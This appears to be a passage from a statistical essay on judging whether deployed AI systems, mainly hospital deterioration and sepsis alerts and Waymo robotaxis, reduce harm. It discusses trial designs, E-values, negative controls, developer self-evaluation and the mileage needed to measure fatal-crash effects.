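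The main outcome is also an imperfect measure of harm, because two of its three parts are staff decisions. If an alert brings a doctor to the bedside, the nurse has less reason to call the emergency team, so calls can fall even if patients are no better off. Deaths are a better measure, but the Stanford study is too small to give a useful estimate of the effect on them. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* describes a before-and-after study of the same score at 11 New Jersey hospitals, which reported that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The Stanford study's interval for deaths includes both a fall that large and no fall.

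Regression discontinuity estimates the effect only for patients near the cut-off. At Stanford, 771 patients reached the cut-off score of 65. If all of them had benefited as much as those at the cut-off, the alert would have prevented about 80 escalations, or 0.8 per hundred patients admitted. But Gallo and colleagues point out that doctors may already notice very sick patients, so an alert might add little for those patients.

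Staff who can see that a patient scored 64 may treat that patient as nearly flagged, which shrinks the gap in outcomes at the cut-off. It is more worrying if staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance, because patients just below the cut-off then get worse care than they would have had without the alert system, and the analysis counts that harm as a benefit of the alert.

### Running the model in silence

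A hospital can also run a model silently, scoring every patient but showing nobody the results. Researchers can then compare patients whom the alert would have flagged with patients whom a live alert did flag. Without silent running, they might compare flagged patients with everybody else, and the alert would appear to increase deaths because flagged patients are sicker. Silent running also defines cases the same way in both groups, without relying on doctors' diagnoses or on reconstructed scores, which researchers had to use in Kaiser Permanente's evaluation.

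Silent running doesn't remove differences in time or place between the silent period and the live one. A hospital that runs its model silently for six months and then switches it on still has a before-and-after study, so seasons and trends can distort the comparison.

The flagged groups can also become less alike once staff see the alerts. In SCREEN, the Saudi sepsis alert trial, the same rule flagged 17.6% of patients on control wards, where the alert ran silently, and 14.6% on wards with the live alert. Some of that gap may come from differences between the patients on the wards, but staff who respond to alerts also change which patients later meet the rule. Comparing only flagged patients would then mean comparing different kinds of patients. Comparing everybody on the ward avoids this, but it dilutes the effect and makes it harder to detect.

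### Starting in random order

Randomizing individual patients to an alert often doesn't work, because a nurse who has learned from alerts on some patients will treat the others differently. Cluster trials therefore randomize whole wards, clinics or clinicians. This costs statistical power, since patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If clusters have m patients each, and ρ measures how alike patients in a cluster are (0 for no more than strangers, 1 for identical), then:

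effective number of patients = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 100 patients per doctor and ρ at only 0.01, 10,000 patients carry about as much information as 5,000 independent ones.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster eventually gets the AI and chance decides the order. The table shows a small version.

| Wards, in random order | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
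| First group | silent | live | live | live |
| Second group | silent | silent | live | live |
| Third group | silent | silent | silent | live |

Hospital managers like this design because every ward eventually gets the tool. Randomization protects only comparisons within a column, where some wards have the live alert and others don't. Silent months come mostly early and live months mostly late, so anything else that changes over time gets mixed up with the alert's effect, and researchers have to model it.

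SCREEN shows how much can depend on that model. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, assigned 45 wards to nine groups of five, with a new group to start using a sepsis alert every two months. The alert used a fixed rule called qSOFA, not machine learning, and fired when a patient met at least two of three criteria for breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state.

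The trial began in October 2019 and ran through the pandemic. According to the results compiled by Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of 29,442 patients on live wards died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 on silent wards. After adjustment for time and other factors, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (interval 7% to 23%).

An adjusted ratio of 0.85 means the model predicted that about 3.7% of the live group would die without the alert. The whole benefit is therefore a predicted rise from 3.1% to 3.7% that didn't happen, as with COMPOSER's forecast. The prediction is reasonable here because 11.8% of the live group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the silent group. If COVID-19 raised a patient's risk of death by about nine percentage points, those extra cases alone would produce the rise. Unlike COMPOSER, SCREEN also had silent wards in the same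 months. But COVID-19 hit some wards much harder than others, and an adjustment that assumes the same change everywhere could be wrong by enough to matter when the effect is half a percentage point.

The benefit appears only after adjustment, which is a better objection to acting on this result than the size of the benefit. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that hospitals shouldn't change anything because the benefit is tiny, but one death avoided per 206 patients, the trial's own figure, would be a very good result for a pop-up message. The article also notes signs of overtreatment. After adjustment, the live group had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney support, and 30% higher odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* gut infection, which antibiotics can cause. These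 could be real harms or effects of the pandemic that the adjustment missed.

Other trials test alerts that do use machine learning. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, describe a Korean stepped-wedge trial of an alert that predicts cardiac arrest. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomized trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which software read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. That trial met its primary outcome.

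### CONCERN and the patients who changed wards

When nurses are uneasy about a patient, they check on the patient and write notes more often than the rules require. CONCERN, a machine-learning model, turns that pattern into a green, yellow or red icon that the whole team can see. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomized 74 units in four American hospitals, half to show the icon and half to continue usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, and *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025.

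The risk of death was 36% lower with CONCERN (hazard ratio 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.78). There were 181 deaths (0.55%) in the CONCERN group and 265 (0.95%) in the other group, which NEJM Journal Watch converts to one death avoided for every 250 patients. The relative reduction is more than twice SCREEN's, although the number of deaths avoided per patient is similar. The result comes from a trial in which both groups ran at the same time, but three features of the analysis weaken it.

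Patients moved between units, and the researchers attributed each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that final shift. A patient could therefore spend a week under CONCERN and count as a usual-care death. Randomization had also put 12 of the 21 intensive care units, where patients are more likely to die, in the usual-care group. The hazard ratio adjusts for time in intensive care, but the raw percentages don't. SCREEN kept patients from switching groups by assigning each one permanently to their first ward.

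The analysis also stopped at each patient's first bad event, so a patient who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer, not a death. CONCERN patients had 25% more unplanned transfers, or about 100 extra, and the hazard ratio implies about 100 fewer deaths. If a third of those extra patients later died, the reduction in deaths would be about 23% instead of 36%.

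Finally, the researchers excluded patients who got a do-not-resuscitate order before any bad event. If the icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders sooner, some of the patients most likely to die would have been excluded from the CONCERN group only. About 100 such exclusions among 33,024 stays would explain the entire result. There is no evidence that this happened, and the lower death rate may well be mostly real. Counting all deaths by the first unit each patient entered would address all three concerns.

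Rossetti and colleagues see extra transfers to intensive care as a sign of timely treatment, while in the Stanford hospital study fewer transfers counted as success. Either interpretation can be right, which is a good reason to prefer deaths as the outcome.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In 2025 it introduced AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to read a red signal before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it silently for the rest.

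Silent running was useful for management as well as research. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red signals left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who didn't, so Penda started coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against colleagues. Later, clinicians with the tool also began to avoid mistakes before it flagged them, and the share of their visits with an initial red signal fell from 45% to 35%. A comparison restricted to flagged visits would therefore have missed part of the benefit.

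Physicians who didn't know which visits had used the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. They applied high standards, since the published figures imply treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI. They also judged only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write better notes could reduce apparent errors without improving care as much. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Among patients reached by telephone, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

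A second trial at Penda made patients' health the main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. An expert panel judged whether treatment had failed.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment failures | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
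| Raw odds ratio | 1.08 | |
| Odds ratio adjusted for clinic and clinician | 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08) | |

The raw figures lean slightly against the AI and the adjusted ones lean in its favour. The likely reason is a difference in mix between the groups, the same problem that made an ineffective robotaxi look 53% safer. Randomizing 103 clinicians doesn't guarantee balance, and they enrolled very different numbers of patients, so the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 329 AI patients and 24 others, and another supplied 90 and 585. If the AI group had a larger share of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw comparison makes the AI look worse than it is. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which supports the adjusted figure.

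The adjusted figure corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Confirming a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% with a simple comparison would take about 11,000 patients in each group, even without allowing for clusters, and the trial had fewer than 5,000. So "no significant difference" means that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The panel again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better with AI, but correct antibiotic use for fever didn't improve, and there is not yet a measurable difference in patients' health.

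### How often observational studies get the randomized answer

The most direct way to test an observational method is to use it on a question that a randomized trial has already answered. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American job programme that had chosen its trainees by lottery. In the trial, the programme raised men's yearly earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from national surveys, as a researcher without a trial would have had to do. The men in one survey earned about $15,600 more than the trainees, so a naive comparison made the training look very harmful. The standard statistical adjustments of the time closed much of the gap, but the estimates varied widely with the comparison group and the model, and some had the wrong sign.

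Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed part of the data in 1999 with propensity scores and came close to the trial's result. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later showed that this success depended heavily on which trainees and which characteristics the analysis included. Related work on job training found that comparisons were more accurate when both groups lived in the same local labour market, answered the same questionnaire and had detailed earnings histories. Local crash benchmarks and silent running meet the first two conditions.

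A bigger test comes from drug research, where the RCT-DUPLICATE project used insurance claims to imitate 32 randomized trials. Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues published its main results in 2023. The correlation between the claims and trial results was 0.82, and 75% of the pairs agreed on statistical significance. For the 16 trials that claims data could imitate closely, the correlation was 0.93 and agreement was 94%. For the other 16, the correlation was 0.53 and agreement was 56%. Close imitation meant studying the same kind of patient, treatment and comparison as the trial. This was hard when, for example, treatment began in hospital, because claims seldom record the individual drugs given there.

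The researchers sorted the trials into these two groups after seeing the results, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. They had also picked trials that looked possible to imitate. Even so, observational studies can get close to the right answer when the data fit the question.

Evaluations of AI rarely meet those conditions. Many of the drug studies compared two active drugs, so patients in both groups had doctors who had decided to treat them. Hospitals with and without an alert may differ in many other ways. The best direct check so far is in breast screening, where the German study's adjusted increase in cancers found was 18% and the randomized MASAI trial's was 29%. The results agree in direction and rough size, though the researchers in the German study had discovered the selection problem and could measure it.

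### What robotaxi operators could randomize

An operator that plans to enter 20 cities could randomize the order. Cities still waiting would be fair controls for those already served, and the comparison would measure the total effect, including extra traffic and any effect on other drivers. *Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, cites a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues that used city-level data and reported more accidents among conventional vehicles, perhaps because drivers take more risks around automated ones. City-level evidence like this is rare, but the companies involved chose their cities, which could bias the result in a way that randomizing would prevent.

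A randomized trial is of little use while robotaxis are rare. If robotaxis drove 1.1% of a city's miles with Waymo's crash record, and every ride replaced one in a human-driven ride-hail car, injuries would fall by about 0.8%. Detecting that would take about 250,000 injuries in each group, or 86 years of San Francisco's total. At 10% of miles, injuries would fall by about 7%, and 3,000 injuries per group would be enough to distinguish that from chance. Cities' injury counts also drift for unrelated reasons, so a real trial would need more injuries than that, but it becomes realistic as fleets grow.

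One Asian ride-hailing platform has assigned some individual trips almost at random. It introduced robotaxis in one district of a Chinese city in May 2022. Riders could request a robotaxi and a human-driven car at once, and the platform's matching system assigned one without regard to the rider's history or preferences. Shen and colleagues compared 5,813 riders who got a robotaxi at least once with 9,407 who had requested one but never got one. The first group's weekly rides rose by 23% relative to the second's.

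They measured demand rather than safety, and their grouping has a flaw that a safety study should avoid. Someone who requests ten rides with a 20% chance of a robotaxi each time has an 89% chance of getting at least one, while someone who requests a single ride has a 20% chance. The "robotaxi" group therefore contains people who were travelling more anyway, and subtracting their earlier travel doesn't correct for this if their travel grew after the launch for some other reason. A safety study should instead compare trips. It would take every request for either kind of car, group the requests by neighbourhood and hour because availability varies with both, and count the crashes on trips by each kind of car.

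As estimated in the first section, a trial of single trips would need 220 million miles per group to detect a halving of serious-injury crashes. Detecting a halving of all injury crashes would take about 12 million, at Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. Shen and colleagues compare their platform with Uber's app, which also offers Waymo's cars, so a company may already hold suitable data. The company would need to record human drivers' crashes as thoroughly as the robotaxis' and include empty miles for both. It could then compare robotaxis with professional drivers on the same streets at the same hours, which crash researchers have so far been unable to do.

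## How much hidden bias would overturn the results

Most deployments have neither a lottery nor a cut-off score, so the AI cases may differ from the others in ways nobody recorded. Researchers can still calculate how strong such a difference would have to be to explain the result. In the 1950s, sceptics suggested that an inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, so a trait that explained the whole gap would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name one. If smokers had got lung cancer only 20% more often, many ordinary differences between the two groups could have explained the gap.

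### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this argument into a number called the E-value. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both AI use and harm to explain the result away, on top of everything the study has already adjusted for. The calculation uses two quantities:

- RR_EU, how many times as common the factor is in one group as in the other
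- RR_UD, how many times as likely harm is with the factor as without it.

Together they can distort a result by a factor of at most:

B = (RR_UD × RR_EU) / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

For example, a factor that quadruples the risk and is twice as common in one group gives B = 8 / 5 = 1.6. If the two quantities are equal, B reaches an observed ratio R when both of them are:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

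For a ratio below 1, R is 1 divided by that ratio. The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, so R = 3.125 and the E-value is 3.125 + √(3.125 × 2.125) = 5.7. The end of the interval closest to 1 is 0.40, which gives an E-value of 4.4. The table repeats the calculation for other results.

| Result | Ratio | E-value | E-value at the weaker end of the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
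| Waymo, police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | 0.32 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Waymo, injury crashes, adjusted for place and hour | 0.18 | 10.6 | 8.2 |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving on arterial roads | 0.31 | 5.9 | not calculated |
| CHARTwatch, before and after | 0.74 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alert | 0.84 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| COMPOSER, against its forecast | 0.83 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

An E-value of 5.7 means that, to overturn the result, conditions that make a crash 5.7 times as likely would have to be 5.7 times as common on human miles as on Waymo's. Even that would be enough only if every human mile had those conditions and 18% of Waymo's did. If the conditions applied to a fifth of human miles and none of Waymo's, they would have to make crashes about 12 times as likely.

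VanderWeele and Ding set no threshold for a good E-value, but they note that factors that change both treatment and outcome two- or threefold are uncommon in biomedical and social research. One of their weaker examples, the link between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, has E-values of 1.8 for the estimate and 1.4 for the interval. They thought a hidden factor of strength 1.4 was plausible. COMPOSER's E-values are lower still, and its published interval is probably too narrow. If a wider interval included no effect, its E-value would be 1, meaning that no hidden factor would be needed to explain the result.

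### Factors that might be large enough

For robotaxis, the obvious candidates for hidden bias are darkness and late hours. Scanlon and colleagues found that human crash rates after midnight are 2.0 to 6.2 times the average, and the share of Waymo's driving done at those hours is about four times the share for human drivers. If both ratios are four, the formula gives a maximum distortion of a factor of 2.3. The actual distortion is a factor of about 1.14, because so little driving happens at those hours, and it makes Waymo look worse.

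The known biases in Waymo's favor are too small to explain away the IIHS result, which would take a factor of 3.1. People in recent car models have roughly 20% fewer injury claims, which could distort the comparison by a factor of 1.25, and the weather that Waymo avoids might contribute another factor of 1.06. Together they come to about 1.3, so the remaining factor of 2.4 would have to come from something else, such as Waymo choosing much safer streets than other drivers in the same city.

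As with the late-night benchmark, drunk driving biases the estimate only if the rider would otherwise have had a sober driver. It looks statistically like a powerful confounder because robotaxis never have a drunk driver.

For COMPOSER, a distortion of 1.2 would be enough to overturn the result. An error in the forecast as large as the winter rise at the English hospitals (10% to 17%) would remove at least half of the estimated effect.

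### What the E-value leaves out

The E-value is calculated from the ratio alone, so it doesn't show whether a hidden factor strong enough to explain the result exists. Tesla's arterial result has a slightly higher E-value than the IIHS result, but Tesla drivers decide when to switch the system on, which is a strong reason to expect a hidden factor. In the Waymo comparison, no driver makes that choice from mile to mile.

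Sjölander and Greenland argue in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (2022) that E-values can mislead in both directions. They used the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients and treated 14 recorded characteristics as the complete list of confounders. Patients who had taken certain painkillers were 1.15 times as likely to get a psychiatric diagnosis after adjustment for all 14, and 1.24 times as likely with no adjustment, so leaving out every confounder distorted the result by only 7%. Yet the 14 confounders together had strengths of 9.9 and 261 by VanderWeele and Ding's definitions, which compare the most extreme combinations of characteristics. Both are far above the unadjusted result's E-value of 1.79, so someone who knew that such strong confounders were missing might have wrongly dismissed the result.

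Looking only for a single large factor is the opposite mistake, because many small ones can add up to a large distortion. Six independent factors that each distort a comparison by 1.2 in the same direction combine to distort it by 3.0, almost enough to explain the IIHS result. One such factor would be enough to explain the COMPOSER result. I find it hard to believe that six such factors favor Waymo, because several that researchers have measured bias the comparison against it.

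VanderWeele and Ding also warn that the E-value doesn't cover measurement errors, which may matter more than confounding in the IIHS study. If the study counted every crash that involved police, along with those the researchers judged reportable or possibly reportable, Waymo's reduction would be about 44% and the E-value would fall from 5.7 to 3.0. For COMPOSER, about 190 extra mild cases could produce the whole effect without any confounding.

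Researchers seldom treat a low E-value as a warning. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported E-values. In only 14 of them, researchers concluded that confounding probably threatened their results. The median E-value was 1.88 where researchers thought confounding was likely to matter and 1.82 where they thought it was not, so E-values seem to have had little influence on their judgment.

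In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) reply that leaving E-values out is often worse, since 52 of 69 comparable papers without them didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They want researchers to give the E-value for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, name the unmeasured confounders they suspect, and compare the E-value with the known strength of such confounders. They also suspect that some researchers report E-values only when the values are large.

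### Outcomes that the AI should not affect

A negative control is an outcome that the AI should not affect. If the AI group does better on it, something other than the AI is probably responsible and may also be inflating the main result.

The method's best-known success concerns flu vaccines. Vaccinated older people went to hospital less often than unvaccinated ones during the flu season. But the difference was almost the same before the season began, when the vaccine had no flu to prevent, because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated (*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness*).

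Researchers can also use a negative control exposure, a change that should have no effect on the outcome. The new electronic records that seemed to raise the odds of death by 27% at an English hospital trust are an accidental example.

UC San Diego could run a similar check on COMPOSER by forecasting deaths among emergency patients with broken hips or heart attacks over the same five months. A sepsis alert should barely affect these patients, but a milder winter or better staffing would. If their death rate was also well below the forecast, the forecasting method would be the likely cause.

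A negative control is informative only if it shares the hidden bias of the main comparison, which is the key assumption in *Negative controls and how to use them*. A control that shows no difference doesn't prove there is no bias, because two opposite biases can cancel, as *Negative controls* points out.

### Robotaxis that other drivers hit from behind

A driver waiting at a red light can do almost nothing to stop the next car from running into them, so being hit from behind is a natural negative control for robotaxis. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 0.60 times as often as they hit human-driven cars (interval 0.35 to 1.03). Waymo had 13 such crashes, compared with about 22 expected for human drivers, so chance could just about explain the difference.

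The 40% may come from a leftover mismatch in the data. The researchers may have judged too many light bumps unreportable, or Waymo may use slower streets. Waymo also drives more at night, when there are fewer traffic queues. If the same bias affected every type of crash, each ratio would have to be divided by 0.60. For all of Waymo's other crashes, the ratio would rise from 0.28 to 0.47, or 53% fewer crashes than human drivers. Dividing instead by 0.35, the bottom of the interval, leaves a reduction of only 19%.

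The other reading is that Waymo's cars really are hit less often because they brake early and gently, which gives the driver behind more time. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) cites some precedent for this, a study by a partnership of carmakers and the US government in which cars with automatic emergency braking may have been hit from behind slightly less often than others. The Waymo researchers conclude that rear hits are probably a poor stand-in for mileage when software does all the driving.

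*Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that 52% of rear-ended robotaxis and 65% of rear-ended human-driven cars were standing still, which allows a rough test. Applied to the IIHS ratio, these shares imply that other drivers hit Waymos 52% less often than human-driven cars when the struck car is stationary, but only 19% less often when it is moving. Smooth braking should help most while a car is moving, so this pattern favours a mismatch in the data as the explanation. The evidence is thin because it combines 13 Waymo crashes with shares from a different sample of more severe crashes.

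Waymo's own larger data set leads to a different result. It lists 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers, who would have been the car in front in about half of them, or 85. Jang's ratio of 0.121 means that robotaxis get hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit the car ahead. If that holds here, they were in front in about 79 of the 88 crashes. The ratio of 79 to 85 is 0.93, close to the 1.0 that a sound benchmark should produce. Unlike the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's adjusts for location and unreported injuries, which may be why the control looks better.

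Two errors could also be cancelling each other out. About half of the robotaxis in crashes have nobody aboard, which lowers Waymo's count of injury crashes. Robotaxis may stop more often than human drivers, which would raise how often they are hit from behind. In same-direction sideswipes, Jang found that the robotaxi was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars.

Waymo's sensors record the data needed to decide between the two interpretations. The most useful figure would be how often other drivers hit a robotaxi that had already been stopped for several seconds, per hour spent stopped in traffic. Smooth driving can't reduce that rate much, so a rate 40% below that of human-driven cars would indicate a mismatch. For moving cars, researchers could compare how hard robotaxis and human drivers brake before being hit from behind, using data from human-driven cars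 that record their own movements.

More crashes would also narrow the interval. At the IIHS human rate, drivers would be hit from behind about 118 times over Waymo's current 271.3 million miles. If the ratio stayed at 0.60, Waymo would have 71 such crashes, and the interval would be about 0.48 to 0.76.

### Developers who evaluate their own products

Scanlon, Kusano and their co-authors, all at Waymo, say they published eight studies of automated driving safety in about two years. The team that built COMPOSER also evaluated it. Developers have the data and understand the system, but they benefit from a favorable result and have many defensible methods to choose from.

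For drugs and medical devices, a 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies. For deployed AI, there are some cases in which a company and outsiders measured the same product:

- **Epic's sepsis score.** Researchers at the University of Michigan found it much less accurate than Epic had reported, as Boussina and colleagues note. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, Epic's figures were 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan's was 0.63.
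- **Cruise's robotaxis.** In 2023 Cruise announced that its cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used mileage that companies had reported to California regulators and found that Cruise crashed significantly more often than their human benchmark in San Francisco. Waymo crashed less often.
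- **Waymo's robotaxis.** Waymo's staff found 55% fewer police-reported crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. The IIHS later found 68% fewer over 50 million.

The Waymo case is reassuring because the outside estimate was more favourable than the company's, though the mileage and benchmarks differed. The Cruise result shows that outside researchers could use similar data and reach a conclusion unfavourable to the operator. These cases are too few and too varied to show how much developers exaggerate on average, and the Epic comparison concerns accuracy rather than harm.

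Selective publication can inflate results even when every researcher is honest. Suppose many hospitals install an alert that truly cuts sepsis deaths by 0.5 percentage points, and each evaluates it on as many patients as COMPOSER's study did. By chance, about 8% of them would find a statistically significant benefit. If only those hospitals published, their average estimate would be more than 2 points, over four times the true effect. COMPOSER's estimate of 1.9 points is about what this process would produce, although we don't know how many similar evaluations went unpublished.

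### Advance plans, public data and outside checks

More data also makes it easier to pick a flattering result. A company that tracks many crash types, severity levels and time periods can wait until one result reaches significance and report that one. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the benchmark, the outcomes, the adjustments and a calculation of how much driving a reliable result will need before the cars have driven many miles. They also want researchers to choose the reporting period before the analysis. A lifetime total like Waymo's 271.3 million miles uses all the data, but it can hide a recent decline in safety.

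Waymo has not always followed this advice, since it switched to reweighted benchmarks after its results were public. But its release notes gave both versions, so outsiders could see the effect of the change.

An advance plan can also turn out to be wrong. The German breast-screening researchers had to replace theirs, but they explained the change and published the data, so readers can judge whether the new method was reasonable.

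Public data has probably done the most to correct mistakes. Critics refuted the New York taxi comparison within days because they could check it against published city figures, but outsiders couldn't refute the Autosteer claim until a lawsuit had produced the mileage records. In December 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote that only one company had released enough data for a rigorous statistical analysis of its safety.

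Outside researchers, including those at the IIHS, still depend on the companies' mileage figures and crash narratives. In Jang's data, the automated vehicle hit the other one in 10.7% of crashes according to the recorded points of contact, but in only 4.1% when a language model classified the crashes from the narratives. If the narratives had led the IIHS researchers to undercount by the same factor, Waymo would have run into the car ahead about 76% less often than human drivers, instead of 91%. Jang's estimate from the recorded points of contact was 88%, which suggests that the narratives' wording had little effect on the estimate for this type of crash.

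Hospitals could easily make similar checks possible. If UC San Diego published monthly counts of patients and deaths for sepsis and for a control condition such as broken hips, any statistician could refit the COMPOSER study's forecast and see how much the estimated effect depends on the forecasting model.

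## Rare deaths, new software and new places

Even if hidden bias explains none of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, the comparison covers only past crashes in five areas, with software that Waymo has since updated, and hardly any of those crashes killed anyone. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis next year wants to know how the current software would affect deaths on its own streets.

### How many deaths to expect

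Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles in the urban areas where Waymo operated. At that rate of 22 per billion miles, about six vehicles would have been in fatal crashes if humans had driven Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles.

The benchmark depends heavily on the city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, calculated fatal crash rates for the 50 most populous US urban areas. Waymo reports that on surface streets (all roads except freeways), drivers in Memphis had 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. In a city with a third of the IIHS rate, we would expect human drivers to have only two fatal crashes over Waymo's miles. An equally safe fleet would have none about 14% of the time, so a record of no fatal crashes would be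 only weak evidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers.

Across the 50 areas, the risk was also 6.2 times higher on weekend nights than during the day on weekdays, and Waymo drives more at night than people do. Applying the multiplier of 1.41 to 1.71 that Scanlon and colleagues found for less severe crashes would raise the expected six to between eight and ten.

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the miles have to be long enough for human drivers to have about this many fatal crashes, where R is the true rate ratio:

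human fatal crashes needed = (1.96 + 0.84 × √R)² / (1 − R)²

The table converts this into miles. The freeway figures for 25% and 75% come from Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, which covers five areas with different freeway death rates. The other figures follow from the formula.

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Human fatal crashes needed | Surface-street miles, at 22 per billion | Freeway miles |
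| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 116 | 5.2 billion | 8.4 to 21.4 billion |
| 50% | 26 | 1.2 billion | 1.9 to 4.8 billion |
| 75% | 10 | 460 million | 0.7 to 1.9 billion |
| 90% | 6 | 280 million | 0.4 to 1.1 billion |

Waymo has therefore driven almost enough miles to show a 90% reduction, but less than a quarter of the miles it would need to show a 50% reduction. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 460 million miles around the middle of 2027 and 1.2 billion around the end of 2030.

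### Two fatal crashes

At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymos. One is the January 2025 crash in San Francisco, described earlier, in which a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars. Police arrested the Tesla's driver for vehicular manslaughter, according to Humanoid Liability.

The other crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's account, quoted in Boing Boing (2025), an empty Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later, another car hit the motorcyclist and drove away.

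The list may be incomplete. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) mentions a fatal collision without giving details, and it could be one of these two or a third. In November 2026 a driver hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and suffered life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

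The Waymo did nothing obviously wrong in either fatal crash, but both have to count, for the same reason as in the New York taxi comparison. If human drivers would have had six fatal crashes, Waymo's two are a 67% reduction, with an interval from 96% fewer to 21% more. If human drivers would have had eight or more, the interval no longer includes zero effect. Whether the evidence on deaths is inconclusive or significant therefore depends on an adjustment to the expected number that nobody has yet worked out for deaths in Waymo's cities. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for an effect on deaths, which is the right position for now.

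### What serious injuries can't settle

Waymo's deaths may not have fallen as far below the benchmark as its serious-injury crashes, which are 95% below it. The two fatal crashes are probably among the three crashes behind that figure, since Waymo's city results imply two crashes with a serious or fatal injury in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. Among human drivers, only about one such crash in ten is fatal. At that rate, two or more of three crashes would be fatal about 3% of the time.

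It may be bad luck. Waymo's count may also miss some serious injuries, because it depends on police reports, while deaths are hard to miss. Teoh and colleagues found two driverless Waymo crashes that the company had reported as causing serious injury by the end of 2024, before either death. If both deaths are among the three in Waymo's count, the count can include only one of these crashes. That isn't necessarily an error, since police may have classified the injuries differently. A few missing cases would barely change the 95% but would greatly change the ratio of deaths to serious injuries.

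A more general difficulty is that fatal crashes involve a different mix of crash types than crashes overall. Scanlon and colleagues found that pedestrian crashes made up 1% or less of police-reported freeway crashes but 9% to 21% of fatal ones. Front-to-rear crashes made up about half of police-reported freeway crashes but 9% to 23% of fatal ones. They warn against assuming that good results in minor crashes will carry over to severe ones.

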